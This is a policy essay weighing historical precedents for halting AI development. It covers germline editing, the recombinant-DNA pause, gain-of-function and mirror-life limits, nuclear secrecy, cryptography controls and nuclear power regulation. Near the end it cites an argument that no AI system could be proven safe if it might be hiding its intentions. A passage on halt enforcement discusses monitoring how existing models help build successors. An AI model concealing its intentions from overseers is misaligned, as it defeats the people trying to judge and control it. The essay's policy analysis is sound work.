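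He Jiankui deceived an ethics process and risked his career, which Karpf had thought no research team would do. Editing an embryo took a few people and ordinary fertility clinics, so fewer colleagues could refuse. The Chinese government treated him as an embarrassment, much as it treated the foam manufacturers who used illegal CFC-11, and had no wish to protect him.

Other scientists disagreed about how to respond to the case. The summit's organisers called the risks too great for clinical trials, but *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes them as adding that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards such trials. In 2019 Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of the CRISPR method, and other prominent scientists called instead for a moratorium on edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country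 could decide for itself. Governments never adopted the moratorium as a common rule.

### What national laws forbid

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues published the fullest count of national rules on germline editing in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020). They looked for laws, guidelines and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant ones in 96. Of those 96 countries, 75 prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of the 75 allow exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly permits it.

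Countries agree much less about editing embryos in a laboratory without starting a pregnancy. *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, the Center for Genetics and Society's summary of the survey, reports that 56 of the 96 countries have no policy on such work, 23 prohibit it, 11 permit it and 6 have unclear rules. The Center campaigns against heritable editing, and two of the survey's four authors worked there.

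In *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, the Center argues that such broad agreement on pregnancies means a global accord may be possible. That seems too hopeful, because the UN's members agreed just as widely about cloned babies in 2001 and still failed to reach an accord. The agreement on pregnancies may also depend on the present state of the technique. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021), a review article, predicts that countries will diverge once scientists show that the technique is safe and effective.

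The count also combines very different rules. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn classified the texts without examining how each one works in its own country, as they explain in *Response to Levrier re* (2021). Some are criminal laws and others are unenforceable guidelines. The American rule is a clause in the yearly budget that stops the FDA from considering any trial with edited embryos. Congress has included it since the end of 2015, and it lapses if Congress ever leaves it out.

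### Did the bans do the work?

Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, names human cloning and germline engineering among the technologies that humanity has chosen either not to develop or to stop advancing. He also lists advanced bioweapons, although the Soviet Union worked on them in its Biopreparat program. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, goes further, noting that countries have barely pursued genetic manipulation even though she thinks it would make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

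Sceptics can answer that governments gave up very little by banning these technologies. Hardly anyone wanted a clone, cloning and embryo editing were dangerous, and no army or economy stood to gain from them soon. Grace herself describes a separate class of technologies that nobody builds because they are worthless, and cloning may belong there. Karpf similarly thinks the case for copying whole people was never compelling, though he also credits public policy.

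Embryo screening explains much of the weak demand for editing. A couple at risk of passing on a disease can use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test the embryos and choose a healthy one. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant disease gene, each embryo has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so five embryos would all inherit it only one time in 32. If both parents are healthy carriers of a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, all five embryos would have the disease only one time in 1,024. Editing would mostly help people who produce very few embryos, and the rare couples who both have the same recessive disease and so pass it to every child.

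Parents who want taller or cleverer children might be a bigger market. But thousands of genes influence such traits, each very slightly, so changing a few would achieve little. Companies already screen embryos, crudely, for height and predicted IQ, which suggests that the demand exists and that editing can't yet meet it. Grace may be right that edited citizens would make a country more competitive, but a government would see little return for the twenty years the children took to grow up, so only a very patient one would act on that.

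Other bans on reproductive medicine offer a way to test the two explanations. When people badly want something that works, a ban drives it underground or abroad. China and India both forbid doctors to tell parents the sex of a fetus, to stop parents from aborting girls, yet in the mid-2000s China recorded about 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls, when about 105 is normal. By contrast, no credible secret cloning clinic has come to light in almost thirty years, even though many countries never passed a law against cloning people.

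Mitochondrial replacement is a closer comparison. Doctors move the nucleus of a mother's egg into a donor's egg to avoid a disease carried in the mitochondria, small structures that have their own DNA. The American budget clause blocks this too. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced that a couple had had a baby after he transferred the embryo in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. Britain had legalised the technique a year earlier, and its doctors reported eight births in 2025. So when a technique looked workable and patients wanted it, a doctor got around the American ban and Britain lifted its own.

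Human cloning is weak evidence that bans work, because the method failed so often that few people had a reason to defy them. Heritable editing is somewhat better evidence. The technique worked well enough for He Jiankui to use it in 2018, and nobody is known to have repeated it in the years after his conviction. The threat of prison probably deterred some imitators, but researchers without patients would not have gone ahead anyway.

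### The companies that want to edit embryos

The best test of whether the norm against edited babies can hold is happening now. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who worked on embryo editing for six years, says in Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* that he saw no sign of anyone pushing it towards the clinic until 2025, when several companies suddenly appeared. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, shut in March 2026 after its founders fell out. Cathy Tie, a co-founder, started another company, Origin Genomics, in New York. A third, Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised $30 million. According to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

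Some of the enthusiasm comes from people who worry about AI, so fear of superintelligence doesn't always bring caution about other technologies. In June 2025 about 100 supporters of genetic engineering met near Berkeley, at a centre used by the community around LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

Embryo editing has improved. CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, which can destroy a whole chromosome in an embryo. Base editing changes a single letter without cutting both strands. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University posted results from base editing in early human embryos. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that the team detected no chromosome damage and that the embryos survived much better than in earlier attempts. Egli and his colleagues still call clinical use premature.

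Investors became interested because the tools improved, so the bans had not been holding back many determined developers before 2025. But the law still shapes what the companies do. Tie told NPR (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026) that she hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to let the FDA consider trials. Lucas Harrington, a founder of Preventive, says his company will publish its safety results before it considers any trial and has no plan to start pregnancies for now. Yet Bibaleze relays reports that Preventive has considered doing early research in countries with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates. Alta Charo, a law professor who has advised governments on the subject, told NPR that "genome-editing tourism" is her main fear.

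NPR also met two prospective customers. Nicole Ezra has an inherited condition that causes bowel cancer, and she lost most of her large intestine at 13. After rounds of IVF, she and her husband, Asaf, had one embryo without the mutation, but the pregnancy ended in miscarriage. They have invested in Origin and given it three embryos with the mutation to use in research. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, doubts that families like theirs are the real market and thinks the companies' business is improving babies. Tie denies that this is true of Origin.

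The sums invested remain small. Preventive's $30 million would have bought fewer than 1,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices. The ban on edited babies surviving this much pressure would be weak evidence that a halt could withstand pressure from the whole AI industry. If a few start-ups break the ban, advocates of a halt will lose one of their favourite examples. Editing may also be cheap for customers. Harrington estimated in 2024 that an edit could cost a few thousand dollars, while gene therapies for people already ill often cost millions.

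In May 2025 three organisations of cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Many of their members treat patients with non-heritable gene therapy and fear a backlash if an edited child were harmed. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines, by contrast, set out conditions for heritable editing, though the country's health law may still forbid it.

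Japan had prohibited pregnancies from gene-edited embryos only in guidelines without penalties. On 17 July 2026 its parliament passed a law that punishes violators with up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Researchers may still edit embryos in the laboratory, but they must submit a plan and wait 60 days. The ban takes effect in July 2027. The bioethicist Tsutomu Sawai, who welcomed the law, said that new safety data or changed ethical views might justify revising it, according to UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing* (2026).

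The old prediction that a ban can't stop a technology is now being made about edited babies. In the Adam Smith Institute's *The implications of designer babies*, Madsen Pirie writes that "since we can't stop it, we might as well embrace it". He expects a British ban to leave the procedure to those who can afford to fly to Singapore. Seed's similar prediction about cloning proved wrong, but cloning never became safe enough to sell. No company is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo. If one does so abroad while the American rule stands, Pirie will have been right that bans send people abroad. If the companies wait for Congress, the law will have held back people who had the money, the customers and a technique they believed in.

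## Limits on research and on publishing knowledge

Most of the bans on cloned and edited babies leave laboratory research legal. A halt to superintelligence could leave research legal only for a while, because better training methods would keep weakening its cap on computation. Scher and colleagues assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a little over four years after signing, a developer could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's upper limit, with less than 10²² FLOP, which nobody would monitor. Some advances also come all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or almost two years of ordinary progress.

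Scientists and governments have tried to hold back knowledge before, and their success has depended mostly on how many people had it, whether those people agreed with the limit, and whether anyone could make money by ignoring it.

### The recombinant-DNA pause

In 1973 biologists learned to splice a gene from one organism into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. Some worried that a strain of *E. coli*, the gut bacterium they used, might escape carrying genes from a cancer virus and infect people. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg led a committee of the field's leading researchers. According to the reference article *Asilomar Conference*, the committee recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, a conference to decide what should happen next, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's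 main funder of medical research.

The moratorium, published that July, covered experiments that would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already carry, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, which ended a broad pause of about seven months. They still barred cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made something harmful. The NIH turned these rules into official guidelines in 1976, began to loosen them substantially within three years, and by the early 1980s let most experiments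 go ahead without special approval.

The rules loosened because the fears had faded. In one test, volunteers swallowed the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it survived poorly in their guts. Nobody could run a similar test on a superintelligence that might escape control.

The biologists agreed with the limit because they had proposed it. California Curated's *The 1975 Asilomar Conference, Where Scientists Decided to Police Genetic Engineering* quotes Berg as later saying that Asilomar had shown scientists to be "capable of self-governance". There were also few biologists in the field, perhaps hundreds worldwide, and there was little money in it yet. The organisers wrote in their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the techniques had no practical application so far, although they expected important ones.

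Businesses were already interested in gene splicing, however. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces both safety fears and commercial hopes to the same early experiment. Stanford University applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the first big biotechnology company, Genentech, started in 1976. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money. In 1977 academics in San Francisco who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and the NIH did not punish them.

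Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar conference while their government was building up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that later used gene splicing to make germs resistant to antibiotics. The pause restrained scientists who worked openly and cared what their peers thought of them, but not the secret Soviet programme.

### Two pauses on dangerous virus research

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. Defenders of such experiments, called gain-of-function research, say they show which mutations to watch for in nature and help in preparing vaccines. Critics say an escaped virus could start the pandemic that the research is supposed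 to prevent.

An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in the experiments, which they extended to a year. The board dropped its objection to revised versions of the papers, and by June 2012, months before the pause ended, both journals had published them in full, including the methods.

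The White House imposed the second pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. It stopped federal funding for experiments likely to make flu or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review by a panel, which looked at only a handful of projects in the following years and cleared the Fouchier and Kawaoka laboratories to continue.

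The Covid-19 pandemic led to a dispute, still unsettled, over whether it began with an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research. The lasting rules followed in July 2026, in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They forbid funding for work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ easier to transmit or reviving an extinct one, if serious harm to society could result. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who had long wanted such a ban, interprets the rules as covering the Fouchier and Kawaoka experiments.

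Research that only might have a forbidden outcome needs review by a single independent panel, and the scientists must change the experiment to prevent that outcome. A scientist who accidentally produces something forbidden must stop and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science money for up to five years. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project carries no such risk.

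The rules still leave two large gaps. Private laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow them, and the government says it needs new legislation to stop dangerous research everywhere. The rules also allow scientists to design a dangerous germ on a computer, unless the work involves a country or institution listed as a foreign concern. MIRI's draft couldn't exempt computer work in this way, since AI research is done on computers.

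The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are so broad that they will hold back work on infectious diseases. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to pay for safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

Perhaps a few dozen laboratories could do this work. Most of their scientists accepted the pauses under pressure, on the understanding that they were temporary, and resumed the experiments when they could. The work produced nothing to sell, so few private investors would pay for it when the government would not. Government funders have far less power over AI research, because companies pay for most of it themselves.

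### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of each. Their proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Antibodies, most antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria work by fitting the shapes of molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape all of them and infect people, animals and crops.

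In December 2024, 38 scientists, by the count of CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, warned against ever making mirror bacteria. They published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who contributed to the report, told The New York Times (2024) that the consequences "could be globally disastrous". Several of the scientists had seen making mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, but changed their minds after studying the risks, while nobody could yet make them.

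Mirror life is probably the closest precedent for scientists turning against a goal of their own field because of an argument about what achieving it would do. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that some of the feared effects are extrapolations, which nobody can confirm without making the organism. Some of the feared effects of superintelligence also can't be confirmed without building it.

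But those scientists gave up little. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay on the warning, describes mirror life as a minor field without much funding. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the journalist Tom Ireland (2026) reports that experts put mirror life 10 to 30 years away and that no group is known to be trying to make it. He adds that the EU, the United States and China have all funded projects in the past. Richard Ebright, a biosafety expert at Rutgers University, called a ban "completely non-controversial" but saw no prospect of such an organism this decade, according to the campaign site GMWatch.

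Institutions have responded quickly to mirror life, considering how remote the danger is. According to the United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" in March 2026 and proposed a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee asked for a worldwide moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 classifies making mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money can't pay for it. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Washington start work on laws and treaties now because they take so long. Scientists met again in Singapore in late September, but as of October 2026 there was no binding global ban.

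The harder dispute is over the steps towards a mirror cell. The immune system largely ignores mirror molecules and enzymes can't easily break them down, so they make long-lasting drugs. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed (mirror) amino acid, according to The Straits Times. The most contested step is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins. It could make mirror drugs more cheaply, but it is also one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell still to be built. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists think nobody should build one, but scientists have not reached a consensus.

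A halt would raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Few people would profit from a mirror bacterium, and people can make mirror drugs without one. But in AI, a method that cuts the cost of training a useful general-purpose model also brings a dangerous one closer, and companies can earn money from every step.

### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

American physicists began voluntarily withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940. A young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the silence meant the Americans were working on a bomb. An AI halt could face the same problem, because researchers who suddenly stop publishing on a topic reveal that they think it is important.

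After the war the United States made nuclear secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing nuclear fuel, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released them. Unlike other government secrets, which an official must classify, nuclear weapons data are "born secret", so a private citizen who works out a bomb design alone may break the law by publishing it. Congress relaxed the rules in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations.

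The rule faced a test in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced it together from interviews and public sources, without access to secret documents. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe free speech, while wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation. Advocates of a halt often weigh the risks in a similar way.

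In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter that contained much of the same information. After six months of legal effort, the government dropped the case as moot, and *The Progressive* printed the article. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. Scher and colleagues, who cite the law as a precedent for their own restrictions, acknowledge that the question is open.

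The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government a related power over patents. Agencies can put a secrecy order on a patent application if they think publishing it would endanger national security. The inventor gets no patent and may not disclose the invention or, in some cases, use it. About 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years, most on inventions that the government paid for.

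Thousands of people knew nuclear secrets, but nearly all of them worked for the government or its contractors, and most accepted the need for secrecy. Nobody else could legally buy a bomb design. Even so, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the wartime bomb laboratory, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, which it copied for its first test in 1949. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible one in under three years. Since then, the main obstacle for countries seeking a bomb has been enriching uranium or making plutonium, rather than learning how a bomb works.

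Controls on AI chips would serve the same purpose in a halt as controls on uranium do for nuclear weapons, but only as long as training a dangerous system takes a great many chips. Better training methods would reduce that number, while a country that has a bomb design still needs several kilograms of plutonium.

### The failure to control cryptography

Until the 1970s, the US government had a near monopoly on cryptography, and nearly all the serious experts worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. A team at MIT soon turned the idea into a practical system.

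American law treated encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineers' association that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings might break this law, but the researchers presented them anyway. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by a professor in Milwaukee, then withdrew it within weeks, after an outcry. The NSA settled for asking researchers to submit papers for voluntary review.

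The export rules lasted longer. In the early 1990s American companies could generally sell software abroad only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student found one such key in eight days by trying possibilities in turn on his institute's spare computers. Within the United States, people could use 128-bit keys, which allow about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possibilities.

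Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 his supporters shipped the code of a newer version to Europe on paper and scanned it back into computers. Daniel Bernstein, a student who wanted to publish his own encryption code, won in two federal courts on free-speech grounds, although the second ruling never became final.

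Commercial pressure ended most American limits on exporting encryption. People would not type card numbers into a website without good encryption, and American software companies complained that foreign rivals were taking their customers. President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and his government dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000.

Scher and colleagues overstate the effect of these rules when they list them among their precedents and say that they prevented the wider private development and use of cryptography until 1996. The rules delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, which probably helped American spies for years. But they didn't stop the research, and people in the United States could use strong encryption freely.

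### Whom a ban on AI research would have to reach

| Knowledge | Who could use it | Did they accept the limit? | Did money pull the other way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Perhaps a few hundred biologists | Yes, they proposed it | Only slightly at first |
| More transmissible viruses | A few dozen laboratories | Under pressure, for a time | No |
| Mirror bacteria | A small field that can't yet build one | Mostly | Only for mirror molecules |
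| Nuclear weapon design | Thousands, mostly on government pay | Mostly | No private market |
| Cryptography | Thousands, in universities and companies | No | Strongly |
| Better AI training methods | Thousands or tens of thousands | Mostly not so far | Very strongly |

Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 people credited in publications on six leading AI models, from GPT-5 to China's Kimi K2. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They think a few hundred of these are critical, and cite the head of an Amazon laboratory who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

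A government could keep track of 5,000 people. Under the draft, inspectors would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and contracts forbidding them to speak would be unenforceable. The draft also suggests paying researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did from 1994 for Soviet weapons scientists whose jobs had disappeared. An international body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which it would watch, and "banned" work, which members could not fund, publish or teach. The American virus policy now makes a similar division.

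The number of AI researchers is the least of the difficulties. Scientists have kept to limits they proposed themselves, and to limits imposed by a funder or employer when nobody else would pay for the work. Neither condition holds for most AI researchers. Many said in the 2023 survey that they saw a real chance of disaster, and some signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, but few have asked for a ban on their own work. Companies also pay them to do the work the ban would forbid. In both respects they are more like the cryptographers of the 1990s than the biologists of 1974.

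Scher and colleagues reply that most researchers want to stay within the law and keep a respectable job, so a ban could begin with funding and publication. This seems right for large projects, because testing a better training method at full scale takes thousands of chips, while Zimmermann needed only a home computer. It works less well for small projects, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few people exploring a different approach to AI on ordinary hardware might escape notice.

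Counting people also assumes that people do the research. Amodei says AI systems now help to build their successors. If that continues, a government with a good model and enough chips could make progress with very few experts, and inspectors would have to monitor how existing models are used as well as what developers train. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough for this to matter, but they warned that such monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer AI advanced before a halt began.

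## Nuclear power and the regulation that slowed it

American limits on cryptography gave way once companies wanted to sell products that the limits forbade. Nuclear power is the strongest example of the opposite, in which rules and public opposition held back something of great economic value. American utilities ordered hundreds of reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s and expected to profit from them. After 1978 they ordered none for about thirty years, although no law stopped them.

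### How American reactors became so expensive

A utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and then, years later, a separate licence to operate it. Opponents could contest either one in hearings and in court, and the regulator could demand design changes during construction. A utility therefore committed its money before it knew the final design or whether it would be allowed to run the plant.

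Safety and environmental rules multiplied in the 1970s. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh each reactor's environmental effects itself. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. writes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the decision affected 88 reactors in permitting, construction or licensing. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 led to new rules on fire protection. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. Critics call this a regulatory ratchet because the rules keep getting stricter and seldom loosen.

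The effects on building sites were large. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1984), a typical plant begun in 1967 took 3.5 hours of manual labour per kilowatt of capacity, while plants due for completion in 1982 to 1985 took 21.6. Builders also came to use more than twice as much electric cable per megawatt. Steel supports for a nuclear plant cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality for other buildings, and nearly all the extra money went on quality control.

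*Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Falk 2008), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, compares what utilities expected to pay to build nuclear plants with what they paid. The table gives overnight costs in 2006 dollars. A plant's overnight cost is what it would cost if it could be built in one night, with no interest to pay.

| Construction began | Reactors | Expected cost per kilowatt | Actual cost per kilowatt |
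|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $612 | $1,279 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $741 | $2,180 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $829 | $2,889 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $1,220 | $3,882 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $1,263 | $4,817 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $1,630 | $4,377 |

Even these figures flatter the industry, because they leave out reactors that utilities finished after 1986 or abandoned.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve, and about half of its core melted. Little radiation escaped and there were no known deaths. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation in 1975, responded with many new requirements while utilities were still building more than 40 reactors. Pielke reports that these reactors had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. These are overnight costs, which exclude interest, so the increase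 reflects redesign and extra work.

The accident also gave local opponents a new way to stop a plant, since utilities now needed workable evacuation plans. On Long Island, the county government and Governor Mario Cuomo refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant. Its owner finished the reactor at a cost of about $6 billion, tested it at low power and agreed in 1989 to close it.

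The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 came eight years after the last American reactor order, so it can't have caused the American slowdown, though it made a recovery less likely. The disaster had more effect in Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors by 1990.

### Why utilities stopped ordering

Utilities had begun to give up on nuclear power before Three Mile Island. They cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13 reactors they had ordered since 1975, and between 1972 and 1983 they cancelled more than 100 reactors, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

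Slower growth in demand was one reason. From 1960 to 1972, American electricity use grew by 7.1% a year, fast enough to double in about ten years. From 1973 to 1982, it grew by 2.6% a year, or 29% over ten years. A utility that planned in 1972 for another decade of growth at the old rate would have overestimated demand in 1982 by about 50%.

But demand can't explain why coal did better. Utilities cancelled fewer than half as many coal units as nuclear units, and in 1982 they still planned to complete 43 gigawatts of coal capacity between 1988 and 1991, compared with 11 gigawatts of nuclear. After inflation, the cost of a nuclear plant had risen more than fivefold since 1971, while the cost of a coal plant had risen about threefold. A coal plant took about five years to build, while reactors with permits from the early 1970s took about ten.

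High interest rates made construction delays more expensive, but they account for less of the cost than headlines of the time suggested. In an Office of Technology Assessment example with 7% inflation, 12% interest and component prices rising 9% a year, taking 12 years instead of eight to build a plant raised its nominal cost by about half but its real cost by only about 14%. Borrowing was a bigger problem for the utilities' finances. Almost 80% of them had excellent credit ratings in 1970, but fewer than a quarter did by 1981.

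Management also affected costs, which varied widely among utilities working under the same federal rules. The McGuire plant in North Carolina was on course to cost $840 per kilowatt and Shoreham about $3,500. Each plant site a utility had already built cut the cost of its next one by 8% to 10%. A public agency in Washington State, with little such experience, started five reactors, finished one and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983.

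Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that 72% of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. They attributed about 30% of the cost increase for the containment building around the reactor directly to safety staff and inspectors interfering with construction. Other causes included redesign and falling productivity. The containment building is only a few per cent of a plant's cost, so the 30% may not hold for the rest. In one survey, workers were idle for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing materials and tools, crowding, and clashes between crews. Rules can also slow work indirectly, by forcing design changes that leave crews waiting.

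Ted Nordhaus argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that regulation is the main cause of nuclear power's high costs. The Cato Institute usually favours less regulation, but its *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* says the effect of regulation is difficult to separate from the effects of management and design. Weak demand probably explains why utilities cancelled so many plants of every kind, and regulation is probably the largest reason nuclear power did worse than coal.

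The American slowdown in nuclear power is only partly an example of restraint, because no American government decided that the country should stop building reactors. Utilities stopped because they expected to lose money, whereas a halt to superintelligence would have to stop companies that expect to make a great deal. Customers also lost little, since coal and gas plants supplied the same electricity. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value forgone by resisting nuclear power at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. It also estimates a loss of 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, presumably from coal smoke. The upper dollar figure is about the size Scher gives for the CFC market.

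### Countries that kept building, and one that closed its plants

France decided to build reactors on a large scale after the 1973 oil crisis. Its state utility built 34 reactors of one type, usually in 65 to 90 months each, and France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Pielke gives the following overnight costs per kilowatt for other countries, in 2010 dollars.

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
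|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s | Up to nearly $11,000 after Three Mile Island |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 until the late 1970s | $2,200–5,700 for those begun from the 1980s to 2004 |
| South Korea | About $3,500 for the first, begun in 1972 | $1,762–2,061 for those begun in 2008–13 |
| China | About $5,180 for a plant begun in 1987 | About $1,300 for the newest |

South Korea kept to a single reactor design and had one company build it repeatedly. China replaced imported parts with domestic ones that cost about half as much. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, studied 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*,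 objected that the study used overnight costs, which leave out interest, and chose its data selectively.

Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that independent checks of Asian costs are also scarce. Low costs may partly reflect weaker oversight. In 2012, South Korea found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts. Still, accounting can't explain such a large gap between countries, so American policy and industry must have contributed a lot to American costs.

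The American slowdown was not worldwide. China generated almost no nuclear power in the early 1990s, but by 2025 it produced 62% as much as the United States, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. American output had been flat since 2006.

Germany went further than the United States and closed working reactors. In early 2011 it had 17, which supplied over a fifth of its electricity, and Angela Merkel's government had just extended their working lives. After the Fukushima accident in Japan that March, she suspended the oldest for three months. They never restarted, and that summer parliament voted to close all the others by the end of 2022. When Russia cut gas supplies during its war in Ukraine, Germany delayed closing the last three, but only until 15 April 2023. This is a clearer example of restraint than the American one, because Germany gave up plants that already worked,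 the last of them soon after an energy crisis. But it could still buy electricity from its neighbours, including nuclear power from France.

### Whether a long ban needs a police state

In *The possibility of an indefinite pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal limits with no fixed end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He argued that a temporary pause might become permanent, as happened with nuclear power in Germany, or that rules might tighten until they amounted to a ban, as in the United States. He thought an AI pause would tend to last because nobody could prove a system safe if it might be hiding its intentions.

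Barnett opposed such a ban because he thought keeping one for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called this conclusion uncertain.

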